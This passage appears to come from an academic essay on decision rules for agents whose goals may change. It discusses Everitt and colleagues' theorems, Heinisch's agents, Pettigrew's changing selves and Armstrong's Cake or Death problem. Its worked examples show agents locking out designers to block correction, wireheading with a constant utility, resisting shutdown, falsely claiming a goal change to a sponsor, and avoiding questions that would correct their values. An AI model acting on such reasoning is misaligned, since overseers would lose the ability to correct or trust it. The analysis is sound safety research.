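1. **The first step.** The agent's first policy is optimal, so its first choice is optimal by u.
2. **Each later step.** Assume that the policy in charge at step t chooses optimally by u. Suppose it installs a successor that would choose badly after some observation. After every other observation, the successor is worth at most as much as the original policy, and after this one it is worth less. Its average value is therefore lower. The policy at step t could have taken the same world action and installed the original policy instead, for a higher value, so it wasn't choosing optimally after all. This contradicts the assumption, so the successor must choose optimally too.

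A chess example with invented figures shows why a single flaw is enough to rule out a successor policy. The opponent makes a common reply 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time. The program's original policy wins 70% of games after the common reply and 50% after the rare one, for an average of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68. A successor plays just as well after the common reply but wins only 20% of games after the rare one. Its average is 0.65, so the program won't install it.

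This step works only if the agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, as Everitt and colleagues assume. If the program were certain that the rare reply would never come, the successor's flaw would not lower the expected utility the program calculates, and the program could install that successor.

Everitt and colleagues concede that part of their result is close to a tautology, because they measure an agent's performance by its original utility function under an accurate forecast, which is exactly what the anticipating agent maximises. They also prove that this carries over to every policy the agent later installs, however it breaks ties.

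### Where the theorem stops

The agent's goal can still change under the theorem. Everitt and colleagues describe the optimal policies as "essentially" non-modifying because they can include changes that don't affect how well the agent does. In an example from the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, an agent has the goal of making paperclips without killing anyone, and it plans to obtain materials and then make the paperclips. While obtaining the materials, it could even drop the part about not killing anyone. If none of its later options would make more paperclips by killing people, it will act the same way with or without that part, so dropping it is also optimal.

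The change is then harmless only if the agent is right about its later options. If the agent gives even a small probability to an observation after which killing would produce more paperclips, dropping the restriction lowers expected utility, so the agent will keep the restriction. An agent that wrongly rules out such an observation doesn't have this reason to keep it.

The theorem also covers only the actions that the agent's own policies choose, though it covers every sequence of observations. Everitt and colleagues call this "on-policy". A later policy may behave terribly after an action that none of the agent's policies would have taken. Everitt and colleagues comment that this should never affect what the agent actually does, and in their model it can't. But in a real machine, a fault or a supervisor can replace the chosen action with another, as in the experiments by Langlois and Everitt.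 The theorem doesn't cover the resulting situation, so the machine's policy may behave badly there.

### Being paid to change

Nothing in the present-value rule tells an agent to preserve its goals at any price. Suppose that a chess program counts each win as one unit of u, and a sponsor offers it five won games if it adopts a new goal, u′, that values draws. The program predicts that its later preference for draws will cost it three wins in total. If W is the number of wins it expects without the deal, and it ignores discounting,

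EU(refuse) = W

EU(adopt u′) = W + 5 − 3 = W + 2

The program accepts because it correctly expects to gain more, by its present values, than it loses by giving up its goal. It would refuse if keeping u′ from then on would result in eight fewer wins.

The same calculation works when the link is uncertain. Suppose the sponsor offers the program five wins in exchange for an attempt to install u′, which succeeds with probability q, and that having u′ would lose the program eight wins. The attempt has an expected value of 5 − 8q wins, so the program accepts it if q is below 5/8, though it would refuse a change that was sure to succeed. The agent weighs P(u′ | h, a) as it would any other risk.

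A threat, like a payment, can give an agent a reason to change its utility function. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter who defends goal preservation concedes that a paperclip maximiser might want to change its utility function if people would otherwise discover what it is and turn it off. Omohundro's retaliating agent similarly changes its utility function to influence how its rivals act.

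The offer breaks modification independence, so it doesn't refute Theorem 16. Modification independence requires the five won games to be equally likely in any two histories that have the same moves and messages and differ only in whether the program has adopted u′. Under the sponsor's offer, the games are certain if the program has adopted u′ and impossible if it hasn't. In the proof, the successor and the original policy face the same probabilities for the next observation, so a successor that is no better after any observation can't be better on average. Here the successor may be worse after every observation and still be better on average, because it is more likely to receive the five games. Hibbard's proof fails at the same step, and his assumption that the environment can't read the agent's program excludes the offer directly.

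The result therefore depends on what the sponsor is paying for. If the sponsor can inspect the code, adopting u′ earns a net two wins. If the sponsor can only rely on what the program reports, the payment depends on a message, which is a world action. Modification independence then holds again, and the program does best to claim it has adopted u′, collect the five wins and keep u.

An agent can also profit from a change of goals without a sponsor. The theorem assumes an ideal agent that already finds the best action by u, but a real program may be a mediocre player. Suppose it wins 60% of its games and could hand over to a far stronger program that occasionally loses on purpose for fun but still wins 80%. The present-value rule favours handing over, because the stronger program wins many more games even though its goals are slightly worse by u.

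### When the present function is wrong

The modifications in Theorem 16 are safe only if the original utility function was good. If it wasn't, the agent protects the error. When designers try to install a corrected function, the agent sees them as proposing a successor with other goals.

The theorem is about changes the agent makes to itself, and the model leaves out changes made by anyone else, but the argument extends easily to them. Suppose a correction would lower u by 20 units, and has a 90% chance of happening if the agent leaves its code accessible and a 10% chance if it locks its designers out. Locking them out then raises expected u by 0.8 × 20 = 16 units, so the agent will do it unless its other effects lower expected u by more than 16 units. An agent with little to lose from the correction would resist it less.

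This objection is that u isn't worth preserving. That premise is about the designers rather than the agent, and it is consistent with every step of the proof. Everitt and colleagues accept the point, writing that safety against self-modification is "of little consolation" if the original utility function is bad. They hope research on learning values will supply a better function to start with. Other researchers have tried to remove the agent's resistance to correction by compensating it for the utility it would lose.

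Designers could also try bribing the agent to accept the correction, since the present-value rule allows for this. But the bribe would have to be valuable according to u, the function they have just found to be wrong. An agent that collects rocks when its designers wanted diamonds will want rocks as the bribe, and a serious enough error in u would make the bribe unacceptable to the designers.

Designers often make a learning agent explore by acting at random now and then, so that it doesn't settle too early on a wrong picture of the world. Even if the agent's goal is well chosen, these random actions lower its expected utility by its own estimate. Everitt and colleagues warn that an anticipating agent may therefore rewrite itself to stop exploring. For a similar reason, it may rewrite itself to stop learning if learning would change its utility function.

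Still, the same calculation makes the agent lock out vandals as well as its designers, since either could leave it with a u′ that serves u less well.

### One goal among several

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a difficulty for arguments like Omohundro's about survival. Even if surviving would help an agent achieve one of its goals, it may not help with the agent's goals taken together. Predicting what the agent will do requires knowing all its goals and how much weight each has.

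The same goes for the preservation of goals. Knowing only that a program values winning at chess, an observer can't infer that the program will protect that value, because a sponsor might offer it something it values more in exchange for giving it up. The formal argument avoids this difficulty because u covers everything the agent cares about, with the weights already settled. Under modification independence, dropping one of its goals then can't improve the total. The objection therefore doesn't affect Theorem 16. But to apply the theorem to an agent they only partly understand, people must assume that the goal they have in mind is the agent's whole utility function, and the objection contradicts that assumption.

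### Does dropping a goal break any rule?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) question whether rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that agents with very different ultimate goals will tend to pursue many of the same intermediate ones, including goal preservation. Southan and colleagues distinguish *means-rationality*, or taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, or choosing one's ends for good reasons. Defenders of the thesis rely only on means-rationality, because they want the thesis to apply whatever the agent's ends are. But according to Southan and colleagues, an agent that abandons a goal doesn't fail to take any required means to a goal it has.

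In an example from the LessWrong discussion, a woman called Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake, and she declines. Declining would be irrational if she still had the goal, but she no longer does. She had it on Monday, but nobody was offering her cake then. So there seems to be no moment at which she has the goal and fails at it.

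Philosophers of practical reason have a related idea, the wide-scope reading, on which rationality forbids a combination of attitudes: intending an end, believing that some means is necessary for it, and not intending the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes three ways to avoid this combination: intending the means, dropping the end, or ceasing to believe that the means is necessary. Dropping the end satisfies the requirement as well as intending the means does. Critics of this reading reply that giving up the belief seems less rational than either of the other two.

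The obvious reply to Southan and colleagues is that Ronya made her mistake on Monday. A critic in the LessWrong discussion makes this point by adapting another of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish the wall. The critic argues that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is choosing something that will prevent it. She needs to keep the goal in order to achieve it, just as she needs to buy the paint.

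Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection and answer that a goal differs from other means. If Marian threw away her paint, she would later have a goal she couldn't achieve, whereas if she loses the goal, she fails to achieve it only after it has stopped being hers. The critic responds that irrationality consists in not taking the means one believes necessary to a goal, rather than in failing to achieve it. Marian already fails to take those means on the first day, whatever happens on the second.

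The recursive formula for the value function keeps u fixed while the policies change, so a blue wall on Tuesday counts in Monday's calculation whether or not anyone still wants it on Tuesday. Southan and colleagues deny that rationality requires an agent to count it. When a commenter asked whether the argument assumes that agents ignore the future or that they don't judge it by their present goal, Southan first said that it assumes neither. He later suggested that an agent could use its present goal to evaluate the future, but treat the goal's failure as irrelevant in any future where it no longer has that goal. He allowed that this might still amount to the second assumption.

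Southan's suggestion, written as a utility function, would count Ronya's failures only while she has the goal. She then expects no failures if she keeps it, because she will eat the cake, and none if she drops it, because the uneaten cake won't count. The options tie, so either is permissible. But two histories with the same cake and the same refusal now have different utilities, depending on whether she changed her goal in between. This breaks modification independence through the utilities, whereas the sponsor's offer broke it through the observations.

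Whether an agent keeps its goal can also depend on where its utility scale puts zero. Suppose a chess program counts only the results of games it plays while it still has its goal. If each win scores 1 and each loss 0, the program keeps the goal, because dropping it would forfeit all future points. If each win scores 0 and each loss −1, the program drops the goal to avoid all future negative scores. The two scales differ only by a constant for each game, which would make no difference to an ordinary expected-utility maximiser playing a fixed number of games. A decision rule that counts results this way therefore needs some account of which scale is right.

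Southan doesn't offer it as a way of making decisions. In the discussion he says that preserving a goal is usually instrumentally rational and that he isn't predicting what AI systems will do. He claims only that abandoning a goal isn't irrational. He also accepts that an agent may have other reasons to keep its goals. Someone who believes murder is wrong may have a moral reason not to become a person who would commit it, and a human might be worse off for losing a goal. But the instrumental convergence thesis can't rely on such reasons, since it is supposed to cover agents without moral beliefs or well-being.

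Theorem 16 still holds for agents that maximise a fixed u, but the objection counts against the broader claim that every rational agent must do so. Some of the critics think the broader claim doesn't matter much. One of them says the agents to worry about are those that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, so that they care about what happens even after their goals change. He expects people to build such agents, because humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful agents that aren't. Southan calls this plausible, but notes that it relies on assumptions about what future systems will be like, and the instrumental convergence thesis was meant to hold without such assumptions.

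## Judging the change by the values it produces

An agent that expects its goals to change could score the later part of its future by the goals it will have then. This is the resulting-value rule:

EU(a) = Σ_u′ P(u′ | h, a) × Σ_w P(w | h, a, π_u′) × u′(w)

This rule differs from the present-value rule only in its last term, which is u(w) in the present-value rule. But the later utility function now determines both what the agent will do and how highly the result is valued.

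If the link is deterministic, the first sum has a single term. Write u_a for the function that action a is certain to produce, and the formula becomes

EU(a) = Σ_w P(w | h, a, π_u_a) × u_a(w)

If an agent judges each action by the utility function it will have afterward, it scores actions that lead to different goals by different functions. Choosing an action then also means choosing the function that scores it, so the agent can get a high score either by bringing about a good result or by adopting a function that gives a high score to whatever happens.

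When an action might or might not change the agent's utility function, its expected value is the average of the values with and without the change, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the chess program can attempt the command that sets its goal to the constant 1, with a 30% chance of success. Success scores 1, and failure leaves the program with its 60% chance of a win. The attempt is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, which is more than the 0.6 the program expects without it, so the program attempts the command.

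### Why the constant function wins

Everitt and colleagues call an agent that follows this rule *hedonistic*, since it wants to be in situations that it will rate highly at the time. In their Definition 10, an action a again combines a world action ǎ with the next utility function u′, and

V(π, h) = Q(h, π(h))

Q(h, a) = Σ_o P(o | ȟ, ǎ) × [u′(ȟǎo) + γ × V(π, hao)]

These formulas don't include the agent's current utility function u, so two hedonistic agents with opposite goals but the same beliefs and options would agree on the value of every action.

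Theorem 14 concerns the policy that installs the constant function 1 at every step, along with any world action at all. It states that no policy has a higher value after any history. The proof is short:

1. Every utility function in the model gives each step a number between 0 and 1. The most that any policy can collect is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + …. Call this total S. Everything after the first term is γ × S, so S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1−γ).
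2. The policy that keeps installing the constant 1 collects exactly 1 at every step, whatever it observes and whatever it does in the world. Its total is also 1/(1−γ).

With a discount factor of 0.9, the maximum is 10. A chess program that expects an average of 0.6 per step from good play would get 6 by keeping its goal and 10 by sending the command and playing any moves at all.

The proof uses an ignoring forecast, but Everitt and colleagues note that the result also holds with an anticipating forecast. The later agent also follows the resulting-value rule, and it cannot do better than keeping the constant 1.

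The theorem depends on utilities having an upper limit of 1. Without a limit, the agent could always install a larger constant, so there would be no best action. The theorem also assumes that the agent can adopt the constant function. An agent without that option would pick whichever available function it expected to score highest. The theorem doesn't show that the command is the only optimal choice, because a program already certain of full reward at every step would gain nothing from it.

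Everitt and colleagues don't work out what the agent does next. In a milder case, it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. In the worst case they describe, it cares only about surviving so that it can keep receiving its score. They note that computer viruses are very simple programs of this kind and can already be hard to stop.

How strongly the agent is motivated to prevent a shutdown depends partly on how it scores being switched off. If being switched off counts as 0 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, an agent with a constant utility of 1 would lose all 10 of its points in a shutdown, so it has a strong reason to prevent one. If utilities ran from −1 to 0 instead, the best constant would be 0, and the agent would lose nothing.

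Ring and Orseau use the same reasoning for their reward-seeking agent with a delusion box. In the case they analyse, the agent's code either stays the same or becomes a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and gets a reward of 0. The original agent sets its box to show full reward forever, so it can lose reward only if its code changes.

### Heinisch's agents and the Simpleton Gambit

Heinisch compares three ways for an agent to deal with a changing utility function. She imagines a screen that displays the agent's goal, which may change with each time cycle.

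- Agent 1 scores every later cycle by the function on the screen now, and acts as though the screen will never change.
- Agent 2 anticipates changes, and scores each cycle by the function that the screen will show in that cycle.
- Agent 3 scores events in hindsight, by the function that the screen will show at the end.

Agent 1 combines the present-value rule with an ignoring forecast. The other two follow versions of the resulting-value rule.

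Heinisch uses the Simpleton Gambit as a test case. Orseau and Ring introduced it in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011) to ask whether several kinds of learning agent would modify themselves to their own detriment. In LessWrong's version, the agent trades its ability to act for reward, and its utility function can stay the same. Heinisch adapts the gambit to changes of goals. An agent that accepts will have maximal utility according to the screen in every later cycle, but it will repeat one default action forever.

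Agent 3 accepts the change because it uses only the final utility function. Agent 2 accepts if its loss in the present cycle, measured by its present function, is smaller than its gain in all later cycles.

That condition is easily met. Suppose the maximum per cycle is 1, and the agent expects 0.6 per cycle if it refuses, or 0 in the present cycle and 1 in each later cycle if it accepts. Accepting loses it 0.6 now and gains it 0.4 in each later cycle, so it accepts if at least two later cycles remain. If it expected 0.95 per cycle from refusing, it would lose 0.95 now and gain only 0.05 in each later cycle, so it would refuse unless at least 20 later cycles remained. The present function still has some influence on Agent 2, but only for one cycle.

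Agent 1 is harder to predict. According to Heinisch, it has trouble predicting how the change would affect its own later decisions, so the two futures look very similar to it. Its choice then depends on whether its present utility function gives any value to what the screen shows.

Heinisch favours Agent 2, mostly by elimination. Agent 1 plans for opportunities that it predictably won't take, and Agent 3 will "wirehead" whenever it can, a term she uses for changing goals as well as tampering with rewards. She also finds Agent 2 rather human. People sometimes choose bliss over the power to shape their future, especially when they couldn't have done much with that power. Self-help books often advise readers to pick goals for the happiness that achieving them will bring. She invites readers to point out flaws in Agent 2.

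One commenter replies that Agent 2 avoids wireheading only if it cannot influence its later utility functions. Otherwise it will steer towards functions that are easy to satisfy. Heinisch agrees that Agent 2 would take the Gambit, though this depends heavily on how many cycles remain, how much it stands to gain and how negatively its present utility function rates the change.

Another commenter proposes a fourth agent, which predicts each later action using the utility function it will have at that time but scores everything by its present one. It turns down Heinisch's Gambit because it wants its *current* function satisfied in the future. She first takes it for Agent 2 "in disguise", then sees the difference and finds a gap in the commenter's formula. What the agent will do later depends on everything that happens in between, so it has to work out its later action separately for each possible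 sequence of events. She corrects the formula and says she likes the new version but is "not sure what to do with it".

The argument by elimination fails because there is a fourth agent, the anticipating agent of Theorem 16. Heinisch objects that Agent 1 mispredicts its own later behaviour. Better forecasting fixes that, and the agent can still score by its present goals.

### What rescaling does to the verdict

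The resulting-value rule compares a number from u with a number from u′, which makes sense only if the two functions use the same units. Expected utility theory doesn't guarantee that they do. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, produces a function that describes the same preferences over outcomes and gambles.

The present-value rule avoids this problem because it scores all the options with the same function. Doubling u doubles every total and does not change their order. The resulting-value rule may score the options with different functions, and rescaling one of those functions can reverse the choice.

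In the two-move game from earlier, if the agent lets the program rewrite its payoffs, it plays A and then B, which scores 10 by u′. If it gives up c units of utility to block the program, it plays A twice and scores 10 − c by u. It therefore never gives up any utility to block the change, whereas the present-value rule would have it give up to 9 units.

But the tie at 10 depends on the arbitrary scale of u′. If every number in u′ is divided by ten, the agent gets only 1 by letting the program run, so it will give up as much as 9 units of utility to stop it. If every number is multiplied by ten, the agent gets 100 when the program runs, so it will give up as much as 90 units to make sure that it does. The later agent has the same preferences and makes the same moves in all three versions.

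Theorem 14 has this problem in an extreme form. The constant functions 1 and 0 both describe an agent that doesn't prefer anything to anything else, yet the hedonistic agent rates the first at the top of the scale and the second at the bottom.

This may not matter for a machine. A program that works by maximising a number in its memory will treat 1 and 0 differently whether or not the difference means anything. Everitt and colleagues draw a lesson for reinforcement learning from the theorem, and it doesn't require comparable units if it is used only as a warning about such programs. Claiming that the program, or anyone else, is better off after the change would require them.

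### People who expect to change

Scoring a change by the agent's later values looks like a clear mistake in the chess program example, but it looks much more reasonable when a person is planning for a later self who will have to live with the results.

In *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes three choices whose effects arrive after 20 years:

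- **Disney.** You love Disney's water parks, and for £100 you can join a 20-year waiting list for the best one yet. You know that by then you will have lost interest in water parks.
- **Immigration.** You are liberal about immigration, but expect to become illiberal. You can choose now which policy your country will have in 20 years.
- **Friendship.** You can accept a dream job that begins in 20 years on the other side of the world. At present you prefer 20 years of a new friendship followed by the job. If you stay, you will by then prefer to keep the friendship for life.

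Pettigrew thinks you should go by your later values in the first case and your present ones in the second. You regard a taste for water parks as optional but your later view of immigration as wrong. In the third case, he thinks that both sets count and that it matters how long you will have each.

An example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) resembles the immigration case. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in several years, and he intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later begs her. An agent following the present-value rule would do the same. Under the resulting-value rule, the nobleman would have no reason to bind a later self who wanted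 to keep the land.

Defenders of the present-value rule can accept the verdict about Disney too. If you now value enjoying your holidays, a trip you won't enjoy scores badly by your present utility function, and your values haven't really changed. Pettigrew later discusses this reply as the "Unchanging Utility Solution" and rejects it as a general answer. It doesn't fit the nobleman very well, because he has no present wish to satisfy whatever attitude to land he ends up with, and he doesn't see his socialism as a means to that.

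In these cases time changes the person's values, while L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices that change them. She calls an experience *personally transformative* if it changes what a person cares about, as becoming a parent often does. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches something that a person can learn only by having it, such as what Vegemite tastes like. Both make it hard to choose by expected utility. A personally transformative choice gives the person a new utility function, and before an epistemically transformative one, the person doesn't know what utility to assign to the experience.

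Pettigrew's answer to the second problem, in *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I*, is to put the unknown number into the probability function:

value of A = Σ_x x × P(my utility for A is x)

Someone who can't imagine how Vegemite tastes can still assign probabilities to these statements, using friends' reports and the faces they make as they eat it. Paul replies in the comments that a number alone is not enough for a choice like parenthood. People normally try to imagine the life they would lead, and if they can't, having a child is something like rolling a many-sided die. Pettigrew accepts the uncertainty and compares it to that of a doctor estimating whether a drug will work for a particular patient.

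### A weighted sum of selves

In his second post, Pettigrew divides a person's utility into three parts so that a single formula gives all three verdicts. The first part covers what the person takes to be objectively valuable, such as a just immigration policy, and only their present view of it counts. The second covers things they value having in their life at any time, such as a friendship, and the formula adds together the views of their present self and every later self. The third covers passing enjoyments, which count only for the self who is having them.

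His book has a simpler structure. In Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, each self has one utility function, and the weights on the selves do the balancing. A *state* s specifies a world w_s, a series of times, and the utility function u_s,i that the person has at each time i. The utility of the state is a weighted sum:

U(s) = Σ_i α_s,i × u_s,i(w_s)

The weights α_s,i add up to 1. The value of an action is then

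V(a) = Σ_s P(s, supposing a) × U(s)

The calculation uses the person's present probabilities but the utilities of several selves. Since a state includes the later utility functions, P(s, supposing a) already contains the link from the action to the later goals. Pettigrew's title alludes to Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), which Pettigrew says comes closest to his own project.

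His main example is Aneri, who has offers to train as a police officer and to work as a conservation officer. At present she values conformity a little more than self-direction. Police work would leave her so little room for self-direction that she would find it frustrating with her present values, but she knows that people tend to take on values that suit their jobs. Her choice determines which later self will exist:

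| | Present self | Later self, if she takes the job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police | 3 | 10 |
| Conservation | 5 | 5 |

Pettigrew gives her past selves no weight in this calculation. Let the present self have weight α and the later self 1 − α. Then

V(police) = 3α + 10(1 − α) = 10 − 7α

V(conservation) = 5α + 5(1 − α) = 5

She should join the police if α is below 5/7 and take the conservation job if it is above. The formula reduces to the present-value rule when α = 1, so she takes the conservation job, and to the resulting-value rule when α = 0, so she joins the police.

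Pettigrew says that police work would suit Aneri's later values "very slightly better" than conservation suits her present ones, but in the table it is twice as good. If the 10 were 5.5, she should join the police only if α were below 1/5.

He also treats the change of values as certain, although in the story it is only likely. If her values change with probability p and otherwise stay the same, police work is worth 3 + 7p(1 − α). With equal weights, this exceeds 5 only when p is above 4/7. So a person who weights both selves equally should turn down police work if the change has at most an even chance of happening.

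### Setting the weights and the units

The formula doesn't specify the weights, and in Aneri's case the choice depends entirely on them. Pettigrew spends the second half of the book on how to set them. In a summary, *Choosing for changing selves I*, he says the constraints on them come from something like a moral duty to one's other selves. Future selves must get some weight because the decision affects them. Past selves may also have a claim if they made sacrifices that put the person where they are now.

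So he rules out the pure present-value rule for people. But "some weight" could be very little. If Aneri gives her later self a tenth of the total weight, she satisfies the constraint and still takes the conservation job, as she would without it.

The number of later selves also matters. If each moment of a life counts equally, the present self is only one among thousands, and the result is close to the resulting-value rule. The book considers Parfit's idea that a person may care less about later selves to whom they are less closely connected, which would move the result away from that rule. If a great change of values weakens the connection, this weighting would also reduce what an agent gains by making the change.

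Like the simpler rule, this one needs utilities in comparable units. Halving the later police officer's utilities turns the 10 into a 5, which makes police work worth less than conservation for every α above 0. Pettigrew insists on a common scale, and compares working without one to averaging the earth's temperature from Celsius readings in the north and Fahrenheit readings in the south.

He gives the problem its own chapter, which examines several ways to fix the scale. One is the familiar Zero-One Rule, which sets each self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. This would stop an agent from gaining by multiplying its later utilities. But it treats a person who barely cares about anything as if they cared as much as a fanatic, and it can't be applied to a constant function, because all the outcomes have the same value.

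### How finely to describe the outcomes

Pettigrew credits Hild with the objection that the weighted sum can rank the same options in opposite orders depending on how much detail is used to describe the outcomes. His example is a decision about adopting a child, Sophie. If the only outcomes are "adopt" and "don't adopt", every self assigns 2 to "adopt" and 1 to "don't adopt", so the weighted sum is higher for adoption.

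A finer description includes whether Sophie turns out to be an introvert or an extrovert. Over ten years, the parent gathers evidence about this and comes to value one temperament or the other differently as it comes in. With equal weights on three points in time, Pettigrew calculates that adopting is now worth 0, which is less than 1.

But the example is flawed, because it gives a third of the probability to states in which the parent has become certain of Sophie's temperament and is wrong. If the probabilities match the parent's confidence at each stage, the finer description also gives 2, and the conflict disappears.

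Other cases do produce it. Suppose that, before finding out Sophie's temperament, the parent will come to love whichever one she has. That later self assigns a utility of 6 to a child of the favoured type and −10 to a child of the other type. It thinks the two are equally likely, so it rates the adoption at 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−10) = −2. Under the finer description, the utility is 6 in every state, because the child always has the temperament the parent has come to love.

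Pettigrew replies that the description must include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. Adding more detail after that won't change anyone's utilities, so it can't change the advice. This requirement is demanding for an agent that could acquire almost any utility function, since almost any detail of the world might matter to one of its possible later selves.

### Acquiring values that are easy to satisfy

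The weighted sum weakens the incentive in Theorem 14 without removing it. Suppose again that the chess program has a 60% chance of winning if it keeps its goal and a 5% chance if it installs the constant 1. Keeping the goal is worth 0.6 whatever the weights are. Installing the constant is worth

0.05α + 1 × (1 − α) = 1 − 0.95α

The program sends the command if the weight on its present self is below about 0.42.

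Paul makes this point about people in the comments on Pettigrew's second post. She imagines a woman who is happily childless and doesn't want to be a parent, but who would be glad to be one if she had a child. Paul asks whether the woman must replace herself with a kind of person she doesn't want to be.

Pettigrew replies that his theory would leave the woman indifferent if having a child would reverse her values, so that she valued parenthood exactly as much as she now values being childless. Strictly, his formula also counts her present self's lasting preference for childlessness, which should tip the balance slightly towards it. If she would value parenthood twice as much, his theory implies that she should have the child, and he writes, "That seems right to me".

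Paul's objection stands even with those numbers. She thinks people want to make such choices by asking who they are and who they want to become, and that a theory on which someone should give up her present self for a higher total leaves this out. Pettigrew accepts the result, and many people might agree with him about parenthood. The result is less attractive when the only merit of the new values is that they are easy to satisfy. His formula has no separate term for that difference, so the weights or the units have to account for it.

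High standards can be a burden for the same reason. In Pettigrew's book, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, the novel will fall short of them, and she will regret writing it. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards, which the novel would have met, and regret not writing it. Pettigrew compares this to Bykvist's example of someone contemplating marriage. Since Cheragh will regret either choice, anyone judging the choice by her later values has to consider how strongly she will regret it.

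The opposite case is someone who will approve of whatever they do. Deborah, another of Pettigrew's characters, has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer around the age of forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. She strongly prefers to wait. But if she doesn't wait, she will probably love her child so much that she wouldn't exchange it for any other, and will be glad she went ahead.

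A similar worry arises about *nudges*, which steer people's choices without forcing them. One test of a nudge is whether the person it influenced approves of it. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew describes a 2019 objection by Paul and Cass Sunstein that a person may approve afterwards only because the nudge changed their values. He looks for a different test, based on his weighted sum. Deborah's later gladness is open to the same objection, because the pregnancy she would be judging is also what would make her glad of it.

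## Treating the later utility function as evidence of correct values

The present-value and resulting-value rules both assume that the agent always knows what it wants. Dewey and Armstrong instead describe agents that are unsure what they ought to want. Such an agent has a set of candidate utility functions and assigns each a probability of being correct, so a change in its values may mean that it has learned more about which one is correct.

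### Correctness as a weight

The agent picks the action with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ_w P(w | e, a) × Σ_u u(w) × P(C(u) | w)

The inner sum is the average of the scores that the candidate functions give the world w, with each function weighted by the probability that it is correct in that world. Dewey's *Value loading* gives the example of a program that completely trusts its programmers. If u rates cake above death, P(C(u) | w) is 1 in a world where the programmers have said that cake is better, and 0 in a world where they have said the opposite.

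Dewey lists several things that are hard to define here, including whether "correct" should mean true or believed by humans, and how to add up different utility functions. Pettigrew faced the second difficulty when he added up the utilities of different selves. The agent also has to forecast its own later actions, as in the earlier formulas, and Dewey expects a real agent may have to guess them.

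If the chess program is certain that winning is the correct goal, P(C(constant 1) | w) is 0 even in a world where it has sent the faulty command. The formula therefore gives the command a value of 0.05, compared with 0.6 for leaving the goal alone. If the designers had instead defined the correct function as whichever one the program ends up with, P(C(constant 1) | w) would be 1 in that world. The formula would then be the same as the resulting-value rule, and the program would send the command.

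### One cake or three deaths

Armstrong tests the formula on a case he calls "Cake or Death", after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. One candidate utility function, u_c, gives 1 for each cake, and another, u_d, gives 1 for each death. The agent thinks each is 50% likely to be correct. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which is correct without losing any utility, and the answer will make it certain.

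If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, because its evenly split values make them worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and a cake worth only 0.5. If it asks, it will do whatever the programmer says.

| World | What the agent makes | Score by u_c | Score by u_d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks, hears "cake" | One cake | 1 | 0 |
| Asks, hears "death" | Three deaths | 0 | 3 |
| Doesn't ask | Three deaths | 0 | 3 |

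A common version of the formula replaces P(C(u) | w) with P(C(u) | e, a), the probability that u is correct given the evidence so far and the action. The agent doesn't know what the programmer will say, so this probability is 0.5 for both functions whether or not it asks. The weights are then the same in every world, so one cake is always worth 0.5 and three deaths are always worth 1.5:

EU(ask) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1

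EU(don't ask) = 1.5

The agent refuses to ask. It knows that it might hear "cake" and then bake one, but it values that cake at only 0.5, even in the world where the programmer has told it that cake is correct. In effect, it applies the present-value rule to the mixture 0.5u_c + 0.5u_d, so it resists learning anything that would replace that mixture. Armstrong calls this the *naive* Cake or Death problem. He warns that the error is easy to make without noticing, and says that Dewey's 2011 paper mixes the two versions by failing to distinguish worlds that look the same to the agent.

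With P(C(u) | w), the weights follow the answer. In the world where the programmer says "cake", u_c has a weight of 1, and in the world where the programmer says "death", u_d does:

EU(ask) = 0.5 × (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) + 0.5 × (0 × 0 + 1 × 3) = 2

Not asking is still worth 1.5, which is less than asking is worth, so the agent asks. It would give up as much as 0.5 for the answer, because the answer lets it make whichever thing is correct.

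### When the agent can predict the answer

Suppose the agent has worked out from earlier observations that the programmer will say "cake". Asking leads to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays evenly split because nobody has told it anything, and it can still cause three deaths, worth 1.5. So it again refuses to ask, even though it is using the better formula. Armstrong calls this the *sophisticated* problem.

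The agent can also be too eager to ask. If it could make three cakes or one death, and knew the answer would be "cake", asking would be worth 3 and not asking would be worth 1.5, so it would give up as much as 1.5 to hear an answer it already knew.

In between, the agent's choice depends on q, its probability that the answer will be "death". Asking is worth (1 − q) × 1 + q × 3 = 1 + 2q. If its values stay evenly split until it asks, not asking is worth 1.5 whatever q is, so it avoids the question whenever q is below 25%. An agent that treated its prediction as evidence of the correct values would already give u_d probability q. Without asking, it could bake a cake worth 1 − q or cause three deaths worth 3q.

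| Chance of hearing "death" | Ask | Don't ask, values still split | Don't ask, values match the prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |

In the last column, asking is always worth at least as much as not asking, and the two are equal when the agent is already sure of the answer.

### Keeping expected correctness constant

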